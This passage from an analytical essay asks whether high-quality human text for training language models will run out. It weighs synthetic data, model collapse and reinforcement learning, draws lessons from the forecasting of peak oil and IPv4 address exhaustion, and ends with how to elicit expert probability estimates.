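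Both experiments used tiny models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories that served as the "real" data. Image models in the second study got slightly worse even when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. Still, keeping the old data is much closer to what developers do than discarding it, since they have archives of the web from before ChatGPT and no reason to delete them.

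Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions. In one experiment with images of faces, the error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to keep growing, so they cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer, who co-wrote both the Gerstgrasser paper and the review, considers the worst scenarios unrealistic but takes the loss of rare material seriously.

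Model collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect synthetic data to fail. But the experiments on accumulating data mainly show that synthetic text need not make models worse, and it can substitute for human text only if it also improves them.

### How far rewriting goes

Most synthetic text in disclosed models is rewritten human text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how useful this text is with a number η (eta), which is 1 if a model learns as much from a rewritten token as from a fresh one and 0 if it learns nothing from it. If η is 0.5, for example, 100 trillion human tokens plus 200 trillion rewritten ones would be equivalent to 200 trillion fresh ones.

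So far, training on rewritten versions of existing text works better than repeating that text, but much less well than training on new text. In one small-scale comparison, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* gave a model limited human text and trained it until more training stopped helping. The paper's rewriting method yielded 2.3 times as many effective tokens as repetition. On benchmark questions, it closed 44% of the gap between repetition and training on entirely new text.

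*It's All Training* describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that PleIAs and its partners generated from about 80 million tokens of source text, mostly Wikipedia articles. They trained a model with 600 million parameters on it, going over the data about twice. The model scored 4.7 points below Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones, although Alibaba trained Qwen3 on at least 80 times as many tokens. It scored 11 to 17 points higher than two models of the same design that the team trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents.

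A thousandfold expansion of human text doesn't necessarily end scarcity, because much of the added knowledge came from elsewhere. The team used a frontier language model to produce examples, trained two smaller models on them and used those to write most of the dataset. All of these models had learned from large amounts of human text. The method passes existing knowledge to a small model very efficiently, but it doesn't show how to train a model better than the best existing one. The 600-million-parameter model also did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

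### Where answers can be checked

The limits of a model that generates training data matter less when a computer can check its output. The model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and a program can keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. The check adds information that the model didn't have, so the text that is kept can be better than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues give the examples of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

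General language models can also learn through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where software checks a proof or runs code to decide which answers to reward. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this raised the accuracy of its model R1-Zero on a difficult mathematics competition from 16% to 71%, without any human-written solutions to imitate. The method needs very little new text, but it starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of human writing.

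In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether synthetic data would work as well for tasks whose answers are hard to check. No program can reliably judge a legal argument, a historical explanation or a piece of advice. The strongest evidence that synthetic data works as a substitute therefore comes from tasks with checkable answers, but people use language models for other tasks too.

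### The case that substitutes fall short

Some prominent researchers think pre-training on human text has already reached its limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In November 2026 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published a report by a panel of 12 experts, including Michael Wooldridge, Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel finds new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and compute for leading models costs too much.

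Their case is stronger than the size of the remaining web suggests. The 300 trillion tokens include a lot of text that is barely good enough to use, and developers like Poolside already have to stretch their best material. Developers have also returned to human text after trying to do without it. *It's All Training* notes that Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 mainly on synthetic textbooks, but added selected web pages back for later Phi models after relying on one kind of generated text had left too little variety. The same review of earlier work reports that, at a fixed compute budget, rewriting improves little once the rewriting model has more than about 3 billion parameters. If that holds, better models won't automatically make better training text.

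The Stanford panel still expects progress, through better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. These are also substitutes for data, and the disagreement is mainly about how much data substitutes can replace. Larger models alone should keep progress going for a few years after the crossing, so a sudden halt is unlikely. It is much more doubtful that progress will continue at the old pace, especially in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

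### A forecast that changes its subject

A forecast of scarcity can prompt research that makes the forecast wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues cited the 2022 forecast as a reason to study repetition, and the 2024 forecast used their results in its larger estimate of the data stock. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites the 2024 forecast and describes its methods as preparation for a future in which compute far exceeds data. Researchers might have done this work anyway, so it's impossible to say how much the warnings mattered. Poolside's report attributes its changes to lessons from training its previous model.

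The published forecast has no way to represent this response. Its demand curves take no account of how much text is left, so the largest dataset keeps growing at full speed until it hits the limit. Suppose instead that growth slows in proportion to the share of the stock already in use:

growth rate = g × (1 − dataset size/stock)

With 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, a fixed stock of 300 trillion and g at the historical rate, the largest dataset would reach half the stock in about September 2027, when the simple formula has it reaching the full stock. It would reach 90% in early 2030 and never quite reach 100%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the date when developers use up the stock depends on how they behave when text runs short. We can't infer that behavior from the trend since 2010, because developers had plenty of text for most of that time.

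Dataset size is also becoming a worse measure of demand for human text as developers add synthetic text. DatologyAI's synthetic text made up about 40% of the 20-trillion-token mix for Trinity Large, if all of it was included. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from that mix, so as few as 10 trillion may have been human-written, fewer than Llama 3 used in 2024. The dataset in *It's All Training* contains a thousand times as many tokens as its source text.

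Human-written and synthetic text can be hard to separate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model related to YandexGPT, divides its training data into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic text, and the semi-synthetic part includes web pages that a model has altered. About 70% of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from datasets that Nvidia released publicly, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Some of Nvidia's releases contain synthetic text, so a developer who reuses such collections may not know how much of the text people wrote.

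Reinforcement learning also makes dataset size less informative, because a model can improve a great deal while its dataset stays the same size. A forecaster who sees the largest dataset level off at 40 trillion tokens can't tell from that number whether developers have run out of good text or found a better use for their compute. To tell which, the forecaster would need separate figures for distinct human tokens, derived tokens and the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the leading developers publish none of them.

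## What forecasts of running out of oil and internet addresses showed

Nobody can yet check whether the largest datasets will be as large as the usable stock of text in 2028, but the dates predicted by some older forecasts of exhaustion have passed. Oil and internet addresses are useful cases because their forecasters faced different problems. Oil forecasters had good records of demand but had to guess how much oil was in the ground. The supply of internet addresses was known exactly, so errors in forecasting when they would run out came from demand.

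### Hubbert's curve

In March 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, told a meeting of oil producers in Texas when American oil production would peak. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that the production of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a chart of yearly production P, the area under the curve is all the oil ever produced:

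total production = ∫ P(t) dt

Total production can't exceed the amount of recoverable oil, so a forecaster who knows that amount and how much has been produced so far has few plausible ways to draw the rest of the production curve.

Hubbert drew his curve so that the area under it equalled 150 billion barrels, his estimate of all the oil the United States would ever produce. The country had produced a little over 50 billion by 1955. Production was still rising, and he had to leave room for a long decline, so almost any curve he could draw peaked at about 1965. In case his estimate was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels, which peaked at about 1970.

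The extra 50 billion barrels would have lasted about 20 years at the 1955 rate of production, but they delayed the forecast peak by only five years. This is because production was rising and most of the additional oil would have come out after the peak. The date when text runs out is even less sensitive to the size of the stock. At the historical growth rate, a stock one-third larger delays that date by only four months, according to the crossing formula.

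American oil production peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. The country produced 3.5 billion barrels that year, about a sixth more than the 3 billion in Hubbert's forecast. Hubbert's main estimate put the peak in 1965, though people remember him for predicting 1970.

### How much oil there was

Other forecasters thought the country had far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists estimates from the years after Hubbert's talk, including 590 billion barrels from a geologist named Zapp. In 1962 Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called that figure conservative. Zapp had assumed that companies would recover half the oil underground. McKelvey thought 75% to 85% was more likely, which implied 885 to 1,000 billion barrels.

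The recovery rate explains only part of the disagreement. Hubbert wrote that companies were recovering about a third of the oil underground, so his 150 billion barrels imply about 450 billion in the ground. Zapp's estimate implies 1,180 billion. Even if they had agreed on the recovery rate, their totals would have differed by a factor of more than two and a half.

A fourfold error in the total would have made Hubbert's date wrong, although a stock one-third larger changed it only a little. If the total had been 590 billion barrels and production had grown by 3% a year from 1955, half of the oil would not have been gone until about 2002. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* recounts that the dispute continued into the 1970s and that McKelvey became the survey's director in 1971, soon after the peak.

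For almost four decades after 1970, Hubbert seemed to be right. By 2008 American production had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

By about 2010 the country had produced more than 200 billion barrels, the larger of Hubbert's totals. He predicted the peak date correctly from a total that was too small. His estimate covered oil "producible by methods now in use", which left out most of the oil in shale.

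Hubbert knew that a new method could produce a second peak in oil production, because one had already done so in Illinois. Glacial deposits cover most of the state, and geologists who relied on surface rocks had found most of the oil they could by about 1910. When geologists began using seismographs there in 1937, they found much more, and production reached a second, higher peak in 1940.

His world forecast was less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and projected that production would peak in about 2000 at two and a half times its mid-1950s level. Actual production in 2000 was more than four times the mid-1950s level and still rising.

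### A review of the peak-oil forecasts

By the 2000s there were many competing forecasts of a world peak. Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009) assessed them for the UK Energy Research Centre in *Global Oil Depletion*, to find out whether physical depletion would limit the supply of conventional oil before 2030. They reviewed more than 500 studies, analysed industry databases and compared forecasts of world supply, according to UKERC's *The global oil depletion report*.

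Steve Sorrell, the lead author, considered forecasts that put the peak after 2030 "at best optimistic", according to The Engineer's *UKERC forecasts oil production peak*. But he saw no point in naming an exact year. In Elektor's *The global oil depletion report*, he explains that the data are unreliable, many factors matter, and production is more likely to level off on a "bumpy plateau" than to peak sharply.

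The review also found that a large new oilfield would delay the peak by only days or weeks. The arithmetic is sound, since the world used about 85 million barrels a day at the time and a billion barrels would have lasted twelve days. But American production recovered because of a technique that companies could apply across whole regions, and a forecaster counting new fields one at a time would not have foreseen the recovery.

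"Conventional oil" also usually excludes oil from shale, so Sorrell and colleagues could be right about it even if the total oil supply keeps growing. The 2022 data forecast had the same weakness because it counted only curated text.

### Reserves and resources

The oil industry distinguishes resources from reserves. Resources are all the oil that geologists think is in the ground, including oil that nobody has found or can afford to extract. Reserves are the part that companies have found and can extract profitably with existing methods.

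At the start of 1956 the United States had 30 billion barrels of proved reserves and was producing 2.4 billion a year. At that rate the reserves would last about 12 years, so someone who mistook them for the whole supply would have expected the oil to run out in 1968. Hubbert expected companies to produce another 97.5 billion barrels, because they would keep finding oil and turning it into reserves.

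Text has similar layers:

| Oil in the United States, 1956 | Billion barrels | Nearest equivalent in text | Trillion tokens |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Originally in the ground, implied by Hubbert's figures | 450 | Everything that people have written online | 3,100 |
| Still to be produced, by Hubbert's estimate | 97.5 | Distinct public text that survives filtering | 100 |
| Proved reserves | 30 | The largest published training datasets | 36 |

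Training on the same text several times is like recovering more oil from a known field, since developers get more out of material they already have. Filtered web text was more like shale, because it had always been part of the resource and a new method made it usable.

Most revisions in this history made the stock larger, but estimates of usable stock can also fall. Geologists once put the world's coal at about 6,000 billion tonnes. By 1956 they had cut this to about 5,000 billion by leaving out beds too thin or too deep to mine, and then to 2,500 billion by assuming that half of that would be lost in mining. Estimates of usable text could fall similarly if more site owners refuse access.

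### A supply known exactly

Internet addresses are the numbers that computers use to deliver data to each other. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) uses addresses of 32 binary digits, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) allocated addresses from a central pool, in blocks of about 16.8 million, to five regional registries, which distributed smaller ranges to internet providers and other organisations.

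Geoff Huston calculated in *Numerology* (2005) that about 220 of the 256 blocks were available for ordinary use. Huston is a network researcher who has spent much of his career at APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. Engineers sometimes proposed releasing another 16 blocks reserved for future use. But existing equipment would have needed changes, and at the 2008 rate of demand the blocks would have lasted only about a year.

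Huston published forecasts of when the central pool would run out, projecting demand by fitting a curve to recent growth and extending it. He noted that running out would end the existing system of distribution, but that IPv4 would continue because addresses already in use would keep working. The NRO, the registries' joint organisation, announced in *IPv6 adoption at critical phase* (2011) that the pool had run out on 3 February 2011.

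| Forecast published | Curve fitted to demand | Projected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Exponential | 2019 | 8 years late |
| September 2003 | Straight line | 2030 | 19 years late |
| October 2005 | Exponential | August 2012 | 18 months late |
| July 2007 | Quadratic | Late 2009 or early 2010 | About a year early |
| October 2008 | Quadratic | February 2011 | None |

### Why the dates kept moving

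Huston (2003), in *IPv4*, saw no evidence that IPv4 addresses would run out within a decade, but they lasted seven and a half years. A month after that article, he decided that growth in the addresses visible on the public internet looked linear, which moved his projected run-out date from 2019 to 2030.

According to Huston (2005), *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited*, the 2030 forecast assumed a constant demand of 3.75 blocks a year. Half a block of that would come from idle addresses returning to use, so the central pool would lose 3.25 blocks a year. The pool had 90 blocks left in 2003, enough for about 28 years at that rate. In reality, the registries took an average of 12 blocks a year.

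In *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited*, a report on Huston's talk, van Beijnum (2003) questioned the linear forecast, pointing out that it used only three years of data. He suspected that holders of large old blocks were still filling them, in which case part of the growth in demand had not yet reached the registries. He also recalled that forecasters ten years earlier had expected the addresses to run out by 2005.

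In May 2007 someone at a meeting told Huston that his exponential curve no longer looked much like the data. He tried other curves and found that a quadratic fitted best, meaning that yearly demand rose by about the same amount each year. According to The ISP Column's *The End of the (IPv4) World is Nigher!* (2007), the new curve brought the forecast date forward from between 2012 and 2014 to late 2009 or early 2010, even though the supply had not changed.

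By August 2008 the central pool had 39 blocks left. Huston (2008), in *The Changing Foundation of the Internet*, expected the registries to take about 15 a year, which would empty the pool in 2.6 years, and forecast that it would run out in February 2011. His range ran from July 2009 to July 2011, extending much further on the early side, perhaps because he worried about a rush for the last addresses. In 2005 he had written that past allocations could not be used to model such a rush.

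He also worried that a few large organisations determined demand. Between January 2007 and July 2008 the registries approved 10,402 requests, and 107 of them, about 1%, accounted for half of the addresses. Forecasters can't rely on individual decisions to average out when demand is this concentrated, though they often can otherwise. Forecasts of the largest training dataset depend on even fewer decisions.

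The early forecasts were unreliable even though the exact supply was known. Those made more than seven years ahead were wrong by 8 and 19 years, while the later ones in the table were all within a year and a half. This is one forecaster's record for one resource, but it fits the calculation for text, in which uncertainty about growth matters most when the crossing is far away.

### After the addresses ran out

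IPv6, the planned replacement for IPv4, has 128-bit addresses, which gives it a vastly larger supply. On the day the pool ran out, ICANN's *Available Pool of Unallocated IPv4 Internet Addresses Now Completely Emptied* (2011) described the internet's future expansion as dependent on IPv6. But the internet kept growing on IPv4 too. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that about 30 billion connected devices share 3 billion public IPv4 addresses.

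They can do this through network address translation. A router gives each device a private address and sends all their traffic out under one public address. It uses the port number in each message to direct replies to the right device. Many networks already used this technique in 2003, and Huston counted it among the reasons demand had been growing slowly.

The registries also let organisations sell addresses to each other. The number that changed hands rose from 4.3 million in 2013 to 44.3 million in 2022 and was 33.4 million in 2025. The price rose from just under $10 an address before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, then fell to an average of $22 by January 2026. APNIC attributes the fall partly to large buyers such as Amazon leaving the market once they had enough addresses. Substitutes also limit the price, since a company that can share addresses or switch to IPv6 won't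 pay much more than either would cost.

APNIC finds it unclear whether trading brought many idle addresses back into use. Two of the largest drops in idle addresses came when the US Department of Defense put big blocks online in 2021 and Amazon did so in December 2024. The total number of allocated addresses grew by only 9% between 2011 and 2025, so address sharing probably made most of the internet's growth in that period possible. Someone who knew the exact exhaustion date in advance still could not have used it to predict how the internet would grow afterwards.

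### How text compares

The table compares text with both older cases.

| Question | Oil | IPv4 addresses | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the stock? | No, geologists estimate it | Yes, exactly | No, forecasters estimate it from samples |
| Does a higher price enlarge the supply? | Yes, companies can afford to extract more difficult oil | No, but it encourages sharing and the sale of idle addresses | A little, through licences and the scanning of printed works |
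| Can outsiders observe use? | Yes, from production statistics | Yes, from registry records | Only where developers publish dataset sizes |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, but each address has one holder at a time | No, and many developers can use the same text |

Forecasting when text will run out is difficult because both the stock and the demand are hard to measure. Hubbert had almost a century of production figures and Huston had daily records from the registries, but forecasters of text have no comparable record. Higher prices would also probably increase the supply of text less than they did the supply of oil, because new writing is so expensive.

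The comparison with oil fails because Hubbert assumed that companies would use up a fixed supply, whereas training on a web page leaves it available for the next model. Adding up the amounts that developers use can therefore overstate how much data they need. Ten countries that each burn 30 billion barrels of oil need 300 billion barrels, but ten developers that each train on 30 trillion tokens may all use the same 30 trillion. The crossing date depends on the largest single dataset, so more developers entering the industry doesn't bring it closer.

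Text use also doesn't have to decline after reaching a limit, so the curve for datasets would only level off. Hubbert's curve falls because oilfields empty, and a country that runs short of oil has to cut back on things it already does.

Past use of training data also reveals much less about the size of the stock than past production does for oil. Hubbert later developed a way to estimate total recoverable oil by fitting his curve to the production record alone, according to Oil & Gas Journal. This can work because depletion slows production long before the oil runs out. But training datasets can also stop growing because developers find a better use for their compute. Someone who fitted Hubbert's curve to the published datasets of 2025 and 2026 could mistake such a choice for depletion and conclude that the world has only about 40 trillion usable tokens.

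The older cases are a better guide to text that someone controls. A publisher can sell exclusive rights, and a social network can keep its users' posts for its own models. As with an internet address, one holder can shut everyone else out, although training doesn't use the text up. The number of competing developers does matter here, and each may run short while the total stock stays the same.

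## What expert judgement adds, and how well it has done

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues projected from a model that developers would almost certainly use up the high-quality text before 2027 if trends continued. But a poll of their own team gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

The two figures are compatible, because a shortage of text slows growth only if developers can't get around it:

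chance of a slowdown = chance of a crossing × chance of a slowdown after a crossing

Suppose the chance of a crossing is 95%, which leaves a little room for trends to change. A 20% chance of a slowdown then implies about a 21% chance of one after a crossing (0.20/0.95). The team evidently expected developers to get past the shortage about four times out of five.

The two curves help estimate only the chance of a crossing. The 0.21 depends on how well substitutes for human text will work, and the team had no model of that. In the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that they understood data efficiency and data quality too poorly to forecast them in detail.

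### Which number matters more

The 95% depends on which text runs out. For all text, the 2022 forecast gave a median date of 2032 from the historical trend and 2040 from the compute-based projection. Averaging the two gives a roughly 70% chance of a crossing by 2040. The poll's 20% would then imply a 29% chance of a slowdown after the crossing, which isn't very different.

Disagreement about what happens after the crossing matters much more. If the chance of a crossing is 95%, someone who puts the chance of a slowdown afterwards at 10% gets an overall chance of about 10%, and someone who puts it at 50% gets 48%. The 2024 revision, which moved the median date from 2024 to 2028, hardly affects the answer, because 2028 is still long before 2040.

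The 0.21 isn't simply the chance that substitutes fail, either. The poll asked about training compute, and developers might keep buying chips even if substitutes disappoint them, to train larger models on the same text or to do more reinforcement learning. Compute growth might also slow first for lack of money or electricity, in which case data wouldn't be the cause. One set of numbers that allows for this is

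0.95 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.20

The 0.50 is the chance that substitutes fall well short after a crossing. The 0.60 is the chance that developers respond by slowing the growth of compute, and the 0.70 is the chance that nothing else has slowed it already. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that someone can think substitutes are as likely as not to fall well short and still agree with the 20%.

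### Amodei's 10% and later views

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%, lower than Epoch's 20%. If a crossing is 95% likely, his figure implies a chance of just over 10% that scaling would stall after one. The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because "scaling" can mean the growth of compute or the improvement of models.

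In August 2023 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, on a naive view, developers weren't far from running out of data, but that he didn't expect it to happen. In *Will scaling work?*, an essay written partly as a debate, Patel quotes him as saying, without going into details, that there are many sources of data and many ways to generate more. The essay's sceptic replies that self-play and reinforcement learning mostly bring out abilities that a model already has.

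Amodei presumably knew about unpublished research, which is a good reason to take his estimate seriously. But he also runs a company whose plans depend on scaling, and outsiders can't check reasons he keeps private.

More recently, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, judged that the limited supply of high-quality web text made AI progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. If so, high-quality text has already become scarce, and other techniques have already made up for it. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because nobody can observe how AI would have progressed in 2025 with more web text.

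Forethought also distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data cover the skills a model needs. The crossing date concerns only quantity. Developers could have plenty of text and still lack examples of, say, good judgement in choosing research projects. Someone who gives a high chance of a "data bottleneck" may mean this kind of shortage, which could occur whether or not the curves have crossed.

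*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It expects natural text to run out around 2029, at about the same time as investors become unable to fund compute growth at its present rate, unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. It also suggests that training in reasoning mostly draws out what the underlying model can already do. If money and text run short together, it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to data, and even in 2040 people may disagree about whether the event in Epoch's poll took place.

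Another essay, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts a serious shortage of text for training runs with the compute of 2028 to 2030. But it acknowledges that its estimate relies on public research on data efficiency from a time when researchers nearly always assumed unlimited data, and that a few years of deliberate searching could produce better methods. The most relevant research is recent or secret, which is a reason to put a wide range on the chance of a slowdown.

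### What the betting markets ask

Forecasting platforms add little. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* covers possible causes of a slowdown. In late 2025, it had 34 traders, and the probabilities were 57% for a shortage of training data, 81% for diminishing advances in algorithms and 72% for strict regulation. Several causes can count at once, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

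The market's 57% is the chance that data is a cause if there is a slowdown, whereas the 20% from Epoch's staff is the chance that a slowdown happens and data causes it. Comparing the two requires an estimate of the chance of a slowdown before 2030. If that chance is 20%, the market's 57% converts to 11%, and if it is 50%, to 29%. The market price is also hard to interpret because an ambiguous outcome pays out at 50% by default, which pulls prices towards the middle.

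In Manifold's *We are going to start running out of data*, nine traders bet on the year a shortage will begin and put 62% on 2026 or earlier. The market cancels all bets if no shortage occurs, so its prices show when traders expect a shortage to start if there is one, not how likely they think one is. In a third market, Manifold's *How will the data shortage for LLM gets solved*, traders bet on whether synthetic data, multimodal data, both or neither would be the main solution by January 2026. None of these markets estimates the probability of a slowdown after a crossing, which is the most disputed number.

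### Experts and models on the cost of energy

Energy technologies offer a better test of experts against models, because researchers had collected experts' probability ranges years before the outcomes were known. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and observed costs. They generated model forecasts as if made in various past years, some by extending the past trend over time and others by using Wright's law. They then compared the expert and model forecasts with the actual costs in 2019.

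The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs better than the experts' did, and their medians were closer. But for almost all the technologies, costs fell further than either the models or the experts had predicted. Verdolini and her co-authors attribute this to policies and to social and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. A model fitted to earlier data would not predict such a change, and the experts didn't foresee it either.

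CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. Six technologies that all benefit from the same climate policies are much weaker evidence than six unrelated ones. If the errors for every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the six would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent cases.

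Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts for 2030 and found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This fits a wider pattern described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which notes that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside the ranges they gave. Narrow ranges could explain why the experts captured fewer outcomes, but not why the experts' medians were further off.

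Some of the error may come from fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. A fall of 80% in ten years is only 15% a year, which sounds much less absurd. He also said that prices could hit a floor, so an expert who predicts smaller falls isn't necessarily being timid.

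This record supports using a model to forecast the crossing date, because forecasters have years of data on dataset sizes. It gives no reason to prefer a model for estimating the chance of a slowdown afterwards, because the models that beat the experts were fitted to long cost histories, and there is no history of what happens when leading developers run out of text.

### How panels have done on AI

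The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey that regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers for forecasts. It also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast years early.

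The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader cautions in a comment on the same page that the set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. By the usual statistical formula, five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%, and the bottom of that range is close to the experts' 14%.

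The question also counted the best score of any model, on problem sets that change over time. Because luck can only raise a record, forecasters should have predicted a higher score than their estimate of a typical one. Part of their error therefore came from misjudging how the benchmark works.

But small samples can't explain the whole pattern. In a paper from September 2025, the Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Still, a quarter of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel did expect fast progress, predicting at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030.

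Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that collected forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores. The median forecasts were about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were fairly close for a test of computer use and a test of software repair. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

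Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggests that some reasoned from a general sense that Cybench was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend on it. As with the energy result, people would have done better by starting from the trend.

### From next year's score to 2040

Correcting the 20% for experts' tendency to underestimate AI progress could raise or lower it. Experts who underestimate how fast developers scale up would expect the crossing too late, which would make the 20% too low. If they also underestimate how fast researchers improve synthetic data and training methods, they would overestimate the chance of a slowdown after the crossing. The crossing is likely by 2040 on most assumptions, so the second error would probably matter more, and the 20% would be too high. That holds only if experts underestimate research on substitutes for data as they have underestimated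 benchmark scores. No panel has tested whether they do.

Forecasting next year's score is also a different skill from forecasting the effects of a shortage. A good forecaster can predict a benchmark score by extending a trend and allowing for some noise, but the effects of a shortage depend on what developers do after a trend has broken. Geoff Huston's early forecasts for internet addresses show the risk, since one of them was wrong by 19 years. Panels can identify people who are good at short-run forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute plans to do, and it would be reasonable to give those people's views more weight. We can only guess how much more until some long-run forecasts can be checked.

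The 2022 poll's record is short but looks good so far. Training compute kept growing after datasets passed Epoch's estimate of the high-quality stock in the spring of 2024, so passing it did not bring a quick slowdown. The forecast still has 14 years to run, though, and an event with a 20% chance over 18 years would most likely not have happened in the first four. If the risk were spread evenly over the whole period, four years without a slowdown would lower the remaining chance only to about 16%. Most of the risk probably comes later, when the larger stock of filtered web text runs short, so the chance should have fallen by even less.

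### Asking for components

One lesson from energy research is that forecasters can get better estimates by asking experts about things they know well and calculating the rest. Sievert and colleagues (2024) did this for new technologies in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much each customer's version had to differ, instead of asking them to predict costs. They then used the historical record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When the method was checked against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

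Overlap is a weak test, because a very wide range will overlap almost anything, and three technologies are a small sample. But the principle suits data exhaustion well, because an expert who works on training data may have a good idea of how much text remains after filtering without having any special insight into what 2040 will be like.

Separate questions for a forecast of data exhaustion might look like this:

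| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many distinct tokens of human text will the largest training dataset contain at the end of 2030? | 10%, 50% and 90% values |
| How many tokens of public human text will be good enough to use by then? | 10%, 50% and 90% values |
| If the dataset has reached the stock, how much human text will the available substitutes be worth? | 10%, 50% and 90% values |
| If the dataset has reached the stock, how likely is training compute to grow less than twofold a year over the next three years for lack of data? | A probability |
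| How likely is something else to slow compute that much first? | A probability |

The threshold of twofold growth replaces the word "significantly" in the 2022 estimate, which different people could have read differently.

Asking experts for the components of a forecast also exposes inconsistencies. Suppose an expert thinks that the largest dataset has 40 trillion tokens today, that the effective stock is 300 trillion and that datasets will double every year. The curves then meet in about three years, in 2029, according to the crossing formula. If the same expert answers 2035 when asked for the date directly, one of the answers has to change. A crossing in 2035 would require datasets to grow by only about 26% a year, and the interviewer can ask whether the expert believes that.

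Errors in the same direction compound in a long chain of conditional probabilities. Someone who sets each of four probabilities a fifth too low ends up with less than half the correct overall probability. It therefore helps to ask for a direct estimate of the overall probability as well, and to discuss any large difference between that estimate and the chain's result.

### Asking for ranges

Interviewers should ask for quantiles instead of a single date or percentage. For example, they can ask for a value that the expert thinks has a 10% chance of being too high, one that has a 10% chance of being too low, and the median. They should ask for the extremes first because people who start with a central figure tend to stay near it.

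Research gives limited guidance on which method to use for eliciting experts' judgements. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, invited 27 clinical experts to give probability distributions for the same quantities in two ways, because few studies had shown whether one method was more useful than another. A forecaster with a small panel should probably worry more about asking clear questions than about the format of the answers.

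Even an honest range from one expert is too narrow, because it leaves out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. A typical expert's distribution is therefore only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's.

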